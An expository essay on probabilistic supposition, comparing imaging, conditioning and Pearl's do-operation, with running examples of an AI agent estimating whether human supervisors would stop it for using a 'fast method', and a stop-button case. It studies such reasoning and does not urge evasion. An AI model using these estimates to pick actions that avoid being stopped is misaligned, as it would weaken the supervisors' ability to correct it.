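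Computer scientists call the first kind of change *revision* and the second *update*. Eva and colleagues compared conditioning and imaging with the standard theories of revision and update for all-or-nothing beliefs, and concluded that conditioning is the probabilistic version of revision and imaging is the probabilistic version of update. An agent should revise when it reads in its own log that it used the fast method, and update when it wonders what would happen if it used that method.

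Lewis's rule does not specify which similarities matter. In the running example we stipulated that the nearest fast world has the same build, but someone who thought that a sound build acting out of character was a bigger departure than a change of build might have chosen differently. Gebharter and colleagues argue for this reason that imaging needs guidance from an account of causation.

Imaging also works less well for partial changes of belief, where A becomes more probable without becoming certain. The obvious extension is to image on A and on not-A separately, then average the results, weighted by the new credences in A and not-A. Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *Imaging Uncertainty* that under this rule, an agent that becomes more confident in the premises of a valid argument can become less confident in its conclusion.

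For example, let the premises be "the agent uses the fast method" and "if it uses the fast method, people stop it", and let the conclusion be "people stop it". Suppose there are three possible cases: the agent uses the fast method and people stop it (probability 0.4), it uses the slow method and people stop it (0.5), or it uses the slow method and people leave it alone (0.1). Both premises are true only in the first case. Suppose also that the nearest world to that case where the premises are not both true is one where the agent uses the fast method and people leave it alone. If credence in the premises rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability that people stop the agent falls from 0.9 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

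Eva and Hartmann prove that this extension has the problem however probability is divided among several nearest worlds, although they find that a less common form of imaging mitigates it. The corresponding extension of conditioning does not have the problem. The problem does not affect an agent that supposes outright that it will do A, but it is a reason for caution in using imaging to learn from uncertain evidence.

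### Mixtures of probability functions

A *mixture* of two probability functions is a weighted average of them. The running example is a mixture of one function that describes a faulty agent, with weight 0.2, and another that describes a sound agent, with weight 0.8. Within each function, imaging and conditioning give the same probability of intervention under A, which is 0.8 for the faulty agent and 0.2 for the sound one. The weighted average of these probabilities is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

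If we average the functions first and suppose A afterwards, imaging gives 0.32 again, but conditioning gives 0.615. Imaging preserves mixtures and conditioning does not. In this example, all of the disagreement between the methods arises when the agent combines its hypotheses about its build.

Imaging moves each world's probability separately, and where it goes depends only on that world and on A. Averaging the two hypotheses before the move therefore gives the same result as averaging them after it. Conditioning divides by P(A), which is 0.9 for the faulty agent and 0.1 for the sound one. If we average first and then condition, the faulty-agent hypothesis gains weight because it made A more probable.

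Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that a rule preserves all mixtures if and only if it is a form of *general imaging*, in which each world sends fixed shares of its probability to one or more other worlds. Lewis's rule is the special case in which a single world gets everything. Leitgeb applies the theorem to groups that average their members' credences. Return to the fruit basket, and suppose that one person gives the three possibilities credences of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 while another gives each 1/3. They have equal say, and they learn that there is no banana. The group's credence in an apple is then:

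| Rule | Each person applies it, then they average | They average, then apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 7/20 | 1/3 |
| Imaging | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A panel of supervisors could face the same choice of order when estimating how often people would stop an agent. With imaging, the order does not matter if the members agree on where each world's probability should go. Leitgeb expects such agreement mainly among people who share the relevant causal knowledge.

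Whether a rule should preserve mixtures depends on its purpose. A supervisor who sees an agent start on the fast method should become more confident that the agent is faulty, and a rule that preserved mixtures would prevent this. An agent estimating the effects of the fast method has no such reason to change its credence that it is faulty, because choosing a method does not change how the agent was built.

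*The Probability of a Possibility* disputes Gärdenfors's further claim that conditioning and general imaging are fundamentally incompatible, and constructs a general imaging function that reproduces conditioning. This is easy for any one probability function P if every world where A is false sends each A-world w a fraction P(w | A) of its probability. But these fractions have to change when P changes, and Gärdenfors's theorem requires them to be fixed. Conditioning can therefore be described as a kind of imaging even though it does not preserve mixtures.

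### When the two methods agree

Conditioning and imaging often agree about a particular act. In the running example, they would agree if faulty and sound builds picked the fast method equally often. But they cannot agree about everything the agent might suppose if at least three worlds have positive probability. Let A be the proposition that a particular one of these worlds is not the actual one. Imaging on A moves all of that world's probability to a single other world, while conditioning spreads it over at least two, so the results differ. Cross (2000), in *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions*, accordingly describes the two as coinciding only in the most trivial models.

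Cross nevertheless proves that imaging on A can always be described as conditioning on some proposition that entails A. The proof uses Popper functions, which are primitive conditional probabilities of the kind Fitelson and Hájek recommend.

For the coin-flipping agents described earlier, such a proposition could be "I use the fast method because the coin told me to", which is stronger than "I use the fast method". An agent that conditions on the stronger proposition gets 0.32, the same as it gets by imaging on A.

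Cross's result applies to any method of belief revision that meets certain minimal requirements, so it doesn't support imaging in particular. But it means that an agent that can only condition could still reach the imaged estimate. The agent would have to find a proposition that makes the act uninformative about the build. It would need to know what normally causes the act to recognise such a proposition.

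## When there is no unique nearest world

Lewis's original rule requires every world to have exactly one nearest A-world. In the running example, we met that requirement by specifying in each world how people would respond to either method. This is harder to do in a second invented case, which involves a stop button.

A person supervises an agent and has a stop button within reach. The agent does not know what the person did, and it has these credences:

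| What happened | Credence | Does the person try another way to stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed the button and it went down | 0.50 | No |
| The person decided not to press it | 0.45 | No |
| The person pushed the button but it stuck | 0.05 | Yes |

Suppose subjunctively that the button had not gone down, and consider the probability that the person would have tried another way to stop the agent. The last two worlds keep their probability because the button already stays up in them, but the 0.50 on the first world, where the button goes down, has to move. The answer is 0.05 if it all moves to the world where the person decides not to press, and 0.55 if it all moves to the world where the button sticks. Neither of these worlds is obviously more similar to the first.

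### Ties and endless sequences

Lewis's example of a tie concerns the composers Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been Italian or both French. According to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there is no good reason to think that either possibility is closer to the actual world than the other.

Chance also produces ties. Schwarz considers a coin that stayed in someone's pocket. If they had tossed it, it could have landed heads or tails, and even someone with complete knowledge of the universe's physical state and laws could not say which.

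Uniqueness can also fail because for every world where the supposition is true, another such world is nearer. Suppose the person pressed the button exactly two seconds after the agent began a task, and we ask what would have happened if they had waited longer. A wait of 2.1 seconds is nearer to what happened than a wait of 2.2 seconds, 2.01 is nearer than 2.1, and so on, so no wait longer than two seconds is the nearest.

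The *limit assumption* rules out such sequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* states it in terms of nested spheres around each world, with more similar worlds in smaller spheres. The assumption is that if any sphere contains an A-world, there is a smallest sphere that contains one.

Lewis argued against the limit assumption and defined conditionals without it. On his definition, "if A, C" is true if some sphere contains an A-world and C is true in every A-world in that sphere. This makes it true that if the person had waited more than two seconds, they would have waited less than 2.01 seconds. The same holds for 2.001 seconds and for every other limit above two, although no wait of more than two seconds is below all of these limits.

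Imaging cannot avoid the problem in the same way, because it must assign probability to particular worlds. With finitely many worlds, at least one A-world is always nearest, but the answer may depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent completes an irreversible step after 2.05 seconds. If it records time in tenths of a second, the nearest longer wait is 2.1 seconds, and the person presses too late. If it records time in hundredths, the nearest longer wait is 2.01 seconds, and the person presses in time.

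A better remedy is to count all sufficiently similar worlds as nearest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as one way to read a selection function. That turns the endless sequence into a tie, which the agent then needs a way to handle.

### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

If several worlds tie for nearest, Lewis counts "if A, C" as true only if C is true in all of them. So in the world where the button went down, it is not true that the person would have tried another way if the button had stayed up, and it is also not true that they would not have. Lewis therefore rejected *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that one of "if A, C" and "if A, not-C" is always true.

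This has an awkward consequence. *Talking about worlds* recounts that Lewis conceded it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would be Italian if he and Verdi were compatriots and that he would not be Italian if they were. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, say the principle has long been controversial but has recently gained support from linguistic evidence. People seem to hear "it is not the case that if A, C would happen" as equivalent to "if A, C would not happen".

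Stalnaker defended the principle with *supervaluation*, a technique Bas van Fraassen had introduced for other purposes. We consider every acceptable way of breaking the tie. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "If the button had stayed up, the person would have tried another way" is true if we break the tie in favour of the stuck button and false if we break it in favour of the changed decision, so it is neither true nor false. But "either they would have tried another way or they would not have" is true however we break the tie.

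Stalnaker can therefore accept that the worlds tie and still keep conditional excluded middle. But this is not enough for decision theory. Gallow distinguishes conditional excluded middle from *counterfactual determinacy*, which requires that for every available act, "the act would lead to this outcome" is true of some particular outcome. The two are equivalent in classical logic, but under supervaluation, "either this outcome or that one would result" can be true even when neither half is true.

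The versions of causal decision theory proposed by Stalnaker and by Gibbard and Harper need determinacy, because they multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of its own conditional:

Score of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A > O) × V(O)

Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes the bet loses either $99 or $100. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true in any world. Both conditionals then have probability 0, so taking the bet scores 0, the same as refusing it.

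The same formula could mislead a supervised agent. Suppose that a random draw after the agent starts decides whether people review the run and stop it. The fast method is worth −10 if they stop the agent and −2 if they do not, while the slow method is certainly worth −1. If it is indeterminate how the draw would go, the formula gives the fast method a score of 0, so the agent prefers it, even though both of its possible outcomes are worse than the slow method's. Conditional excluded middle does not help, because the formula has no term for the probability that one outcome or the other would result.

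One could also insist that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even for a coin that nobody tossed. Schwarz compares this to *molinism*, a theological view on which an omniscient being knows such facts. On this view, Lewis's rule works as before, and the probability of a conditional again equals the imaged probability. Schwarz objects that nothing explains why, if you know that an untossed coin is fair, your credence that it would have landed heads should be 1/2. If facts about untossed coins are independent of facts about chance, knowing the chance of heads should not settle that credence.

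In the stop-button case, this approach would split the first world into one version where the button would otherwise have stuck and another where the person would otherwise have decided differently. The agent would then have to divide its credence of 0.50 between the two versions, with no more information than it had before.

### Dividing a world's probability

General imaging lets a world divide its probability among several A-worlds, so it can handle ties without assuming that there is a fact about how they break. The rule needs a weight T_A(v, w), which is the fraction of world v's probability that goes to world w when the agent supposes A. For each v, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over the A-worlds. In the notation used so far, the formula that Leitgeb gives is:

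P(w \ A) = the sum, over all worlds v, of P(v) × T_A(v, w)

P(C \ A) is the sum of P(w \ A) over the worlds w where C is true. We also assume that an A-world keeps all its probability, so T_A(w, w) = 1 if A is true in w.

With this formula, we can image the eight original worlds of the running example without sorting them by how people would respond. People stop 80% of faulty builds and 20% of sound builds that use the fast method. So each slow world with a faulty build sends 0.8 of its probability to the fast, faulty world where people stop the agent, and each slow world with a sound build sends 0.2 to the corresponding sound world. The slow worlds have a total weight of 0.02 for faulty builds and 0.72 for sound ones, and the fast worlds where people stop the agent already have 0.16. This gives the same answer as before:

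P(I \ A) = 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.32

But 0.32 is no longer the probability of the conditional "if the agent used the fast method, people would stop it". On Lewis's definition, that conditional is true only in the fast worlds where people stop the agent, so its probability is 0.16. The conditional "if the agent used the fast method, people would not stop it" has probability 0.10. Neither conditional is true in the remaining worlds, which have a total probability of 0.74.

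In general, the imaged probability of C is at least as high as the probability of "if A, C". Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* proves this briefly by comparing what each world contributes to the two probabilities. Call the A-worlds that receive some of a world v's probability the nearest A-worlds to v.

1. To find P(A > C), go through the worlds and add P(v) for each world v where C is true in all the nearest A-worlds. Other worlds add nothing.
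2. To find P(C \ A), go through the same worlds and add P(v) multiplied by the fraction of v's probability that goes to worlds where C is true.
3. If C is true in all the nearest A-worlds to v, that fraction is 1, so v adds P(v) to both totals.
4. If C is false in at least one of them, v adds nothing to the first total and 0 or more to the second.

The second total is therefore at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if, for some world with positive probability, C is true at some of the nearest A-worlds and false at others, and some of that world's probability moves to those where C is true.

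The same reasoning applied to not-C sets an upper limit on the imaged probability:

P(A > C) ≤ P(C \ A) ≤ 1 − P(A > not-C)

For the fast method, these limits are 0.16 and 0.90, the same range that Joyce's conditions on supposing allowed. For another attempt to stop the agent after the button stays up, the limits are 0.05 and 0.55. An agent that used the probability of the conditional as its estimate would always report the lower limit, so it might badly underestimate how likely people are to stop it.

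### Equal shares and shares by prior probability

Let s be the fraction of the first world's probability that goes to the stuck-button world. The probability of another attempt is then 0.05 + 0.50 × s, and each way of choosing the nearest worlds and their weights gives a value for s:

| Where the 0.50 goes | s | Probability of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All to the changed decision | 0 | 0.05 |
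| To both worlds, in proportion to their prior probabilities | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| To both worlds equally | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| All to the stuck button | 1 | 0.55 |

When n A-worlds are tied as the nearest to a given world, the simplest rule gives each of them 1/n of that world's probability. *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging* (Rens and Meyer, 2018) sets out a version of this rule in which the distance between two worlds can be the number of basic facts on which they differ.

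Equal shares are a problem because they depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we split the stuck-button world into one where a spring jams and one where dirt blocks the button, there are three nearest worlds instead of two. The probability of another attempt rises from 0.30 to 0.05 + 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.38, although we have learned nothing about buttons or people.

Splitting the weight equally also leaves out relevant evidence. In the running example, it would move half the weight of every slow world to a world where people stop the agent, which gives P(I \ A) = 0.16 + 0.37 = 0.53. But people stop only a fifth of sound builds that use the fast method, and most of the weight moved comes from sound builds.

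Rens and Meyer also propose letting every world contribute probability to every A-world, with nearer worlds contributing more. Their numerical example fits an agent that is certain it uses the slow method and has credence 0.3 that a supervisor is on duty. When the agent supposes that it uses the fast method, dividing each world's probability equally among its nearest A-worlds leaves that credence at 0.3. One of the distance-based rules raises it to 0.46, because some probability also moves from worlds without a supervisor to worlds with one. This is a poor estimate of the method's effects, since the agent's choice doesn't affect when supervisors are on duty.

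*Prior-weight* sharing divides a world's probability among its nearest A-worlds in proportion to the probability each already has. *The Probability of a Possibility* builds this into its definition of general imaging. Under this rule, the result doesn't depend on how finely we describe a stuck button, because splitting one world into several versions leaves their total share unchanged. In the running example, if only fast worlds with the same build count as nearest, the rule gives 0.32. The fast worlds with a faulty build have weights of 0.144 and 0.036, a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, and the weights of those with a sound build are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8.

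The shares are undefined if all the nearest A-worlds have probability 0. An agent that is certain it will not use the fast method would again have to divide 0 by 0, which imaging was supposed to avoid. *The Probability of a Possibility* avoids this by assigning relative weights even to worlds the agent has ruled out. Those weights have to come from something other than the agent's current credences.

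### Why conditioning also gives 0.10

Conditioning on the button staying up removes the first world and rescales the other two, so the probability of another attempt is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. This is the same as the prior-weight answer because the nearest worlds in that calculation are all the worlds where the button stays up. Whenever every world where A is false treats all A-worlds as equally near and shares by prior probability, each A-world w ends up with

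P(w) + P(not-A) × P(w)/P(A) = P(w)/P(A)

which is P(w | A). Similarity then plays no part in the result.

If we treated every fast world in the running example as equally near to every slow world, regardless of build, prior-weight sharing would also give 0.615 instead of 0.32. An agent could therefore follow a rule called "imaging" and still treat its acts as evidence about its build.

More broadly, Schwarz says that general imaging is "fairly empty" until we specify where the weights come from. Using P(w | A) as the weights turns it into conditioning. Using P(w) would return the agent's original credence in C, but the requirement that all the weight go to A-worlds rules this out.

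For an agent with given credences P, general imaging allows exactly the probability functions that meet Joyce's three conditions. If Q meets them, each A-world w has at least as much probability under Q as under P, so we can let every world where A is false send w the fraction (Q(w) − P(w)) / P(not-A) of its probability. Over all the A-worlds, these fractions add up to 1, and imaging with them produces Q.

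Gärdenfors's requirement that the weights stay fixed when P changes rules out conditioning as a general policy, but it does not determine which weights an agent with one set of credences should use. Pearl's two constraints on similarity are one attempt to specify those weights.

### Objective chance as the source of the weights

A third way to divide a world's probability is by objective chance, so that T_A(v, w) is the chance, in world v, that w would come about given A. If A is tossing a fair coin, half the probability of a world where nobody tossed it goes to worlds where it lands heads and half to worlds where it lands tails. The imaged probability of C is the average chance of C given A, weighted by the probability the agent gives each world.

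Several accounts of subjunctive supposition are closely related. Schwarz shows that the expected-chance account is a form of general imaging. So is the account that divides the worlds into hypotheses about how things depend on the agent's act, conditions on the act within each hypothesis and averages the results. This second account gave 0.32 in the running example, where the two builds were the hypotheses. Skyrms (2013), in *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, similarly concludes that conditional probabilities and selection functions are alternative ways of calculating the same quantity for chancy conditionals.

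Chance gives the wrong answer if the agent has information that the chances don't reflect. In one of Schwarz's cases, a fair coin has already landed heads and you did not bet. If betting would not have affected the toss, you would have won by betting on heads, even though the chance of winning before the toss was only 1/2. A supervised agent could be in the same situation. Suppose people review one run in ten, picked at random beforehand, and stop any reviewed run that uses the fast method. If the agent knows that they picked its run, it should expect them to stop the run if it uses the fast method, even though the chance of this before the draw was only 1/10.

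In another case, a cat spent the night in one of two rooms and came out unharmed. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2. Schwarz argues that, on the supposition that the cat stayed in room 2, your credence that it survived should be much higher than 0.02, its chance of surviving there. If the rooms were equally likely to begin with, the cat's survival makes room 2 twice as likely as room 1, so your credence that it was in room 2 should be 2/3. In the worlds where it was in room 2, the supposition is already true and the cat is alive, so your credence in its survival on that supposition should be at least 2/3.

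Letting A-worlds keep their probability solves the cat case but not the coin case. If you did not bet, imaging still needs weights for the worlds where you did, and the chances before the toss give the wrong ones. Schwarz accepts the chance account only for agents without inside information about how chance events turn out. An agent choosing its next act usually meets this condition, because the relevant events have not happened yet. The account is less suitable for an agent that is reviewing a past run or can see the results of earlier random draws.

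Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, proposes replacing chance with the credences of an ideal expert who reasons faultlessly and is always as fully informed as possible at the time. After the draw, such an expert would know which runs people were going to review.

### Williams's objection to chance

Williams (2012), in *Counterfactual Triviality*, raises a problem for those who link credence in conditionals to expected conditional chance. As Schwarz reconstructs it, the argument relies on Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, if you know the chance of something is x and have no inside information about whether it happens, your credence in it should be x.

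If an agent knows the chances and has no inside information, then by the Principal Principle its credence in "if A, C" equals the chance that this conditional is true. Suppose that credence also equals its probability of C after imaging on A, with weights that come from chance. Then the credence equals the chance of C given A, so the chance of "if A, C" must equal the chance of C given A.

This is Stalnaker's equation with chance in place of credence, so Lewis's triviality argument applies to it too. If chances change by conditioning on what happens, the chance of "if A, C" has to equal the chance of C. Suppose the figures for a sound build in the running example are chances. The chance that people would stop it if it used the fast method is 0.2, and the chance that they will stop it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, but Williams's argument would imply that the two are equal.

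Schwarz first replied that the argument refuted the use of chance to set the weights but not imaging in general, because the weights could come from other sources. Schwarz later decided that it did not refute the use of chance either, because a similar contradiction follows even if we simply stipulate that "if A, C" means "the chance of C given A is 1". Since a stipulation cannot be false, the contradiction must come from one of the assumptions about chance.

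The Principal Principle conflicts with the assumption that chances change by conditioning. Let H be the hypothesis that a certain set of chances is the current one. Your credence in H given H is 1, so the principle implies that those chances give H a probability of 1. Now suppose a coin lands heads and the chances change. Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so the new chances still give H a probability of 1. But H is now false, because the old chances are no longer current.

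Lewis and Ned Hall had already proposed a revised principle in 1994 for other reasons. The revised principle sets your credence in something, given H, equal to its chance conditional on H. This change removes the conflict and blocks Williams's proof. The chance account of supposition has to be adjusted to match, by also conditioning each set of chances on the hypothesis that those are the current chances.

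Williams suggested in conversation that one could keep the original principle if only the chances of ordinary events changed by conditioning, and not the chances of facts about chance. Schwarz answers that a defender of the link between conditionals and imaging could then exempt conditionals in the same way. Wu (2022) also objects to Williams's proof, arguing in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models* that two of its four premises apply to different types of counterfactual and so cannot be combined.

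Schwarz's reply seems enough to let chances supply the weights, but it does not guarantee that the relevant chances exist. Gallow notes that Lewis and Skyrms assumed a definite fact about what the chances would be under each act, while Howard Sobel and Joyce allowed for cases without one. For those cases, Joyce requires only that the imaged probability lie between two limits, which the agent calculates from the chances that are definite. If there is no definite fact about the chances in the world where the button went down, the limits for another attempt are again 0.05 and 0.55.

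### When the button could have stayed up

If there are definite chances in the stop-button case, they depend on the time. Before the person decides, the chances may match the agent's credences, making a changed decision nine times as likely as a stuck button. Dividing the 0.50 in that proportion gives an answer of 0.10. Once the person has decided and their finger is pushing down, the button can stay up only by sticking, and the answer is 0.55.

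Schwarz suggests using the chances shortly before the supposed event. He also notes that when we suppose an event at a particular time, the relevant worlds usually match actual history until shortly before it. Both points favour the stuck button. Choosing the changed decision would be *backtracking*, which means supposing an event by changing the earlier facts that led to it instead of holding the past fixed. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's objection about failed buttons is to a shutdown design that relies on this kind of supposition.

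Even with the past held fixed, 0.55 is not the right estimate for every purpose, because "the button did not go down" leaves open what kept it up, and the agent may need an estimate for one particular cause. Suppose that cause is a jam. The world where the person pressed the button becomes one where the button sticks and they try another way. If the person had decided not to press it, they never notice the jam. The probability of another attempt is therefore 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55.

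If the agent instead supposes that the person decides not to press the button, both worlds where they pushed it change into worlds where they leave it alone. The probability of another attempt is then 0, below all four answers in the table, because even the world where the button stuck has to change. Neither calculation needs tie-breaking weights, because each supposition specifies what keeps the button up.

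## Imaging and the do-operation in causal models

A causal model describes how each event in an example comes about, including the agent's act. To suppose that the act occurs, we change the part of the model that produces it and leave the rest unchanged. This gives definite weights for general imaging if the model is right and contains the common causes of the act and of human intervention.

### Graphs, equations and the do-operation

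A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the running example, the build has arrows to the method and to human intervention, and the method has an arrow to human intervention. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it, and its *descendants* are those we can reach from it by following arrows. The method's only parent is the build, and its only descendant is human intervention. We assume throughout that following arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

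*Structural equations* state how each variable gets its value. With B for the build, M for the method and I for human intervention, the running example has three:

B := f_B(u_B)

M := f_M(B, u_M)

I := f_I(B, M, u_I)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and not the other way round. Each u stands for everything else that influences the variable. Sjölander (2026) writes decision problems in this form in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, and points out that we can treat the u's as independent only if the model includes every common cause of any two of its variables. If a heavy workload made agents hurry and made people less watchful, workload would need its own node.

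In one possible f_I, u_I is a random number between 0 and 1, and people stop the agent if u_I is below the stopping rate for that build and method. For example, if u_I is 0.75 and the build is faulty, people stop the agent if it uses the fast method (rate 0.8) but not if it uses the slow method (rate 0.7). This f_I reproduces the three groups we used for Lewis's rule.

Once we fix all the u's and set the method, the equations have exactly one solution, and that solution is the nearest world. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) relies on Halpern's earlier result that causal models without loops correspond to a subclass of Lewis's nearest-world models.

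The do-operation do(A) replaces the equation for M with "M := fast" and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The build no longer influences the method, so the method no longer carries information about the build.

We can also describe the operation using probabilities alone. A world's weight is the probability of its build, times the probability that this build picks that method, times the probability of what people then do. The do-operation removes the middle factor. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, writes this as a division:

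P(w | do(A)) = P(w) / P(A | the build in w) if A is true in w, and 0 otherwise

| World | Weight before | Conditioned on A | After do(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, fast, stopped | 0.144 | 0.554 | 0.16 |
| Faulty, fast, left alone | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.04 |
| Sound, fast, stopped | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.16 |
| Sound, fast, left alone | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.64 |

Conditioning divides all four weights by 0.26. The do-operation divides the faulty builds' weights by 0.9 and the sound builds' by 0.1, which returns each build to its original share. The same calculation is easier if we condition on the method within each build and then average over the builds:

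P(I | do(A)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

P(I | do(not-A)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

If the agent already has evidence about its build, it should condition on that evidence before applying the do-operation. The do-operation keeps this evidence and discards what the act would reveal about the build. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) sets out Pearl's order of steps, which is to update on the evidence, change the model, then calculate. Suppose the agent notices a symptom that raises its credence in a fault to 0.5 and tells it nothing else about how people will respond. Its estimates of the probability of human intervention become 0.50 for the fast method and 0.40 for the slow one.

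In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl shows that the do-operation is a kind of conditioning in a larger model. We add a switch as another parent of the method, with the settings "idle" and "set to fast". When the switch is idle, the build influences the method as usual, but when it is set to fast, the agent uses the fast method whatever its build. Conditioning on "set to fast" gives 0.32. The coin in the earlier example of agents that sometimes choose at random works the same way.

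### Deriving do(A) from imaging

Pearl obtains the do-operation from general imaging by adding two constraints:

- Worlds with the same past count as equally near, and nearer than worlds with a different past.
- A world divides its probability among its nearest A-worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities.

The "past" here means every variable that the act does not influence, regardless of when it gets its value. Pearl defends the first constraint by measuring similarity by how many mechanisms we would have to alter. We can turn a slow run by a sound build into a fast run by the same build by altering only the choice of method. To get a fast run by a faulty build, we would also have to alter the agent's construction.

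Let z be a possible past and y a possible way for everything else to go. Let w be a world where A is true, the past is z and the rest is y.

1. By the first constraint, w receives probability only from worlds with past z where A is false. Their total weight is P(z and not-A).
2. By the second constraint, w gets a fraction P(w) / P(z and A) of that weight. This fraction equals P(y | z and A).
3. So w gains P(y | z and A) × P(z and not-A).
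4. It also keeps its original weight, which is P(y | z and A) × P(z and A).
5. The two amounts add up to P(w \ A) = P(y | z and A) × P(z).

The original weight of w was P(z) × P(A | z) × P(y | z and A), so step 5 is that weight divided by P(A | z). This division is the do-operation, which is why prior-weight sharing among worlds with the same build gave 0.32 earlier.

The result depends on both constraints. We get 0.615 again if we ignore the past and share probability in proportion to the priors, and 0.53 if we hold the past fixed but share probability equally.

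The fraction in step 2 is the same for every world that contributes to w. Pearl notes that adding up the probability of all worlds with past z before redistributing it therefore gives the same result. This is why 0.32 does not depend on whether the slow agents that people would have stopped under the fast method are the ones they actually stopped.

The answer to a question about a particular run depends on whether the fast method ever prevents an intervention that would have happened under the slow method. Suppose operators force an agent to use the fast method and people stop it. The probability that they would have left it alone under the slow method is 0.10/0.32 = 0.31 if the fast method never prevents an intervention, but it could be as high as 0.22/0.32 = 0.69 if the fast method sometimes does.

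The second constraint reverses an earlier suggestion by Joyce, one of imaging's main defenders. In *Causal reasoning and backtracking*, Joyce (2009) recalls suggesting in 1999 that the nearest worlds receive equal shares of probability, and adds, "I wish I had those lines back". An agent that began by thinking some of the nearest worlds likelier than others has learned nothing that should change its mind about this. Joyce calls the revised rule *Bayesianized* imaging.

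Because the weights now depend on the agent's credences, Gärdenfors's theorem no longer guarantees that the rule preserves mixtures. For example, suppose an agent considering only sound builds thinks it equally likely that a lenient or a strict team supervises it. Under the lenient team, sound builds use the fast method 30% of the time, and people stop 10% of those runs. Under the strict team, sound builds use it 10% of the time, and people stop 50% of those runs. If the agent images under each hypothesis and then averages the results, it estimates a 0.30 probability that people will stop a run that uses the fast method. If it averages the hypotheses first and then images with a model that has no variable for the team, its estimate is (0.03 + 0.05)/0.40 = 0.20. The team is a common cause of the method and the response, and once the agent includes it in the past, both orders give 0.30.

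### What the agent has to know

The formula requires the probability of each possible past and the probability of human intervention given the act and that past, but not the structural equations. Joyce shows that in a model with no missing common causes, instead of holding the whole past fixed, the agent can hold fixed just the act's parents, which Pearl calls adjustment for direct causes. Here the only parent is the build.

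How finely to divide the past is a causal question that probabilities alone cannot answer. Joyce illustrates this with a drug trial in which 60% of patients up to the age of 65 recover, whether or not they take the drug. But Joyce's figures imply that 25% of those under 25 recover with the drug and 67% without it, while for those between 25 and 65 the figures are 83% and 50%. The finer division is right if age really changes how the drug works; otherwise, the difference between the age groups is spurious and the coarser division is better. An agent faces the same choice when it divides past runs by build, time of day and operator.

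Each kind of build must also use the fast method at least sometimes. If sound builds never used it, the agent could not learn from the logs how people respond when a sound build does, and P(I | do(A)) could be anything from 0.16 to 0.96. The structural equation for I would still give a value for this case, but the agent would have to learn it from another source, such as a written policy on when to halt a run.

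Now suppose that nobody recorded the builds. Out of 1,000 runs, the logs show 260 fast ones, of which people stopped 160, and 740 slow ones, of which people stopped 86. Without further assumptions, people might have stopped all of the 740 slow agents if they had been fast, or none of them. The same holds for the 260 fast agents if they had been slow. This gives the following limits:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
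|---|---|---|
| P(I given do(A)) | 0.16 | 0.16 + 0.74 = 0.90 |
| P(I given do(not-A)) | 0.086 | 0.086 + 0.26 = 0.346 |

The difference between the two methods could then be anywhere from −0.186 to 0.814, so we cannot even tell from the logs whether the fast method makes human intervention more likely. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not narrow these limits. If we assume that the fast method never prevents an intervention, the lower limit for A rises to 0.246 and the upper limit for not-A falls to 0.246, which determines the direction of the effect but not its size.

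Randomising the method would also show the size of the gap. If a coin decides which method the agent uses, the build no longer influences the choice, and simple counting gives 0.32 and 0.22 even if nobody knows there are two builds. With about 160 runs of each method, the gap of 0.10 would be twice its standard error.

Operators may be unable to set the method directly. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that do(x) is informative even about variables nobody can set, because its effect limits what other measures can achieve by changing those variables. Suppose operators can only give agents an instruction, which makes 60% of them use the fast method regardless of build and affects people's response in no other way. The probability of human intervention is then 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.28. No instruction that works only through the method can change this probability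 by more than 0.10.

Pearl applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying acts and receiving rewards. The agent learns the effects of the acts it tries, but it needs a causal model to predict the effects of an untried act. An agent that had used only the slow method in training would therefore need a causal model to estimate how people would respond to the fast one. In some models, however, no algorithm could work out the effects of an untried act from the acts already tried.

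### Supposing that one of several things happens

The do-operation sets a variable to a particular value. In the running example, "the agent does not use the fast method" specifies such a value only because the slow method is the sole alternative. If there were three methods, this supposition would leave open which of the other two the agent uses, so no single equation in the model could represent it. Imaging would still give an answer because it can take any proposition as its supposition.

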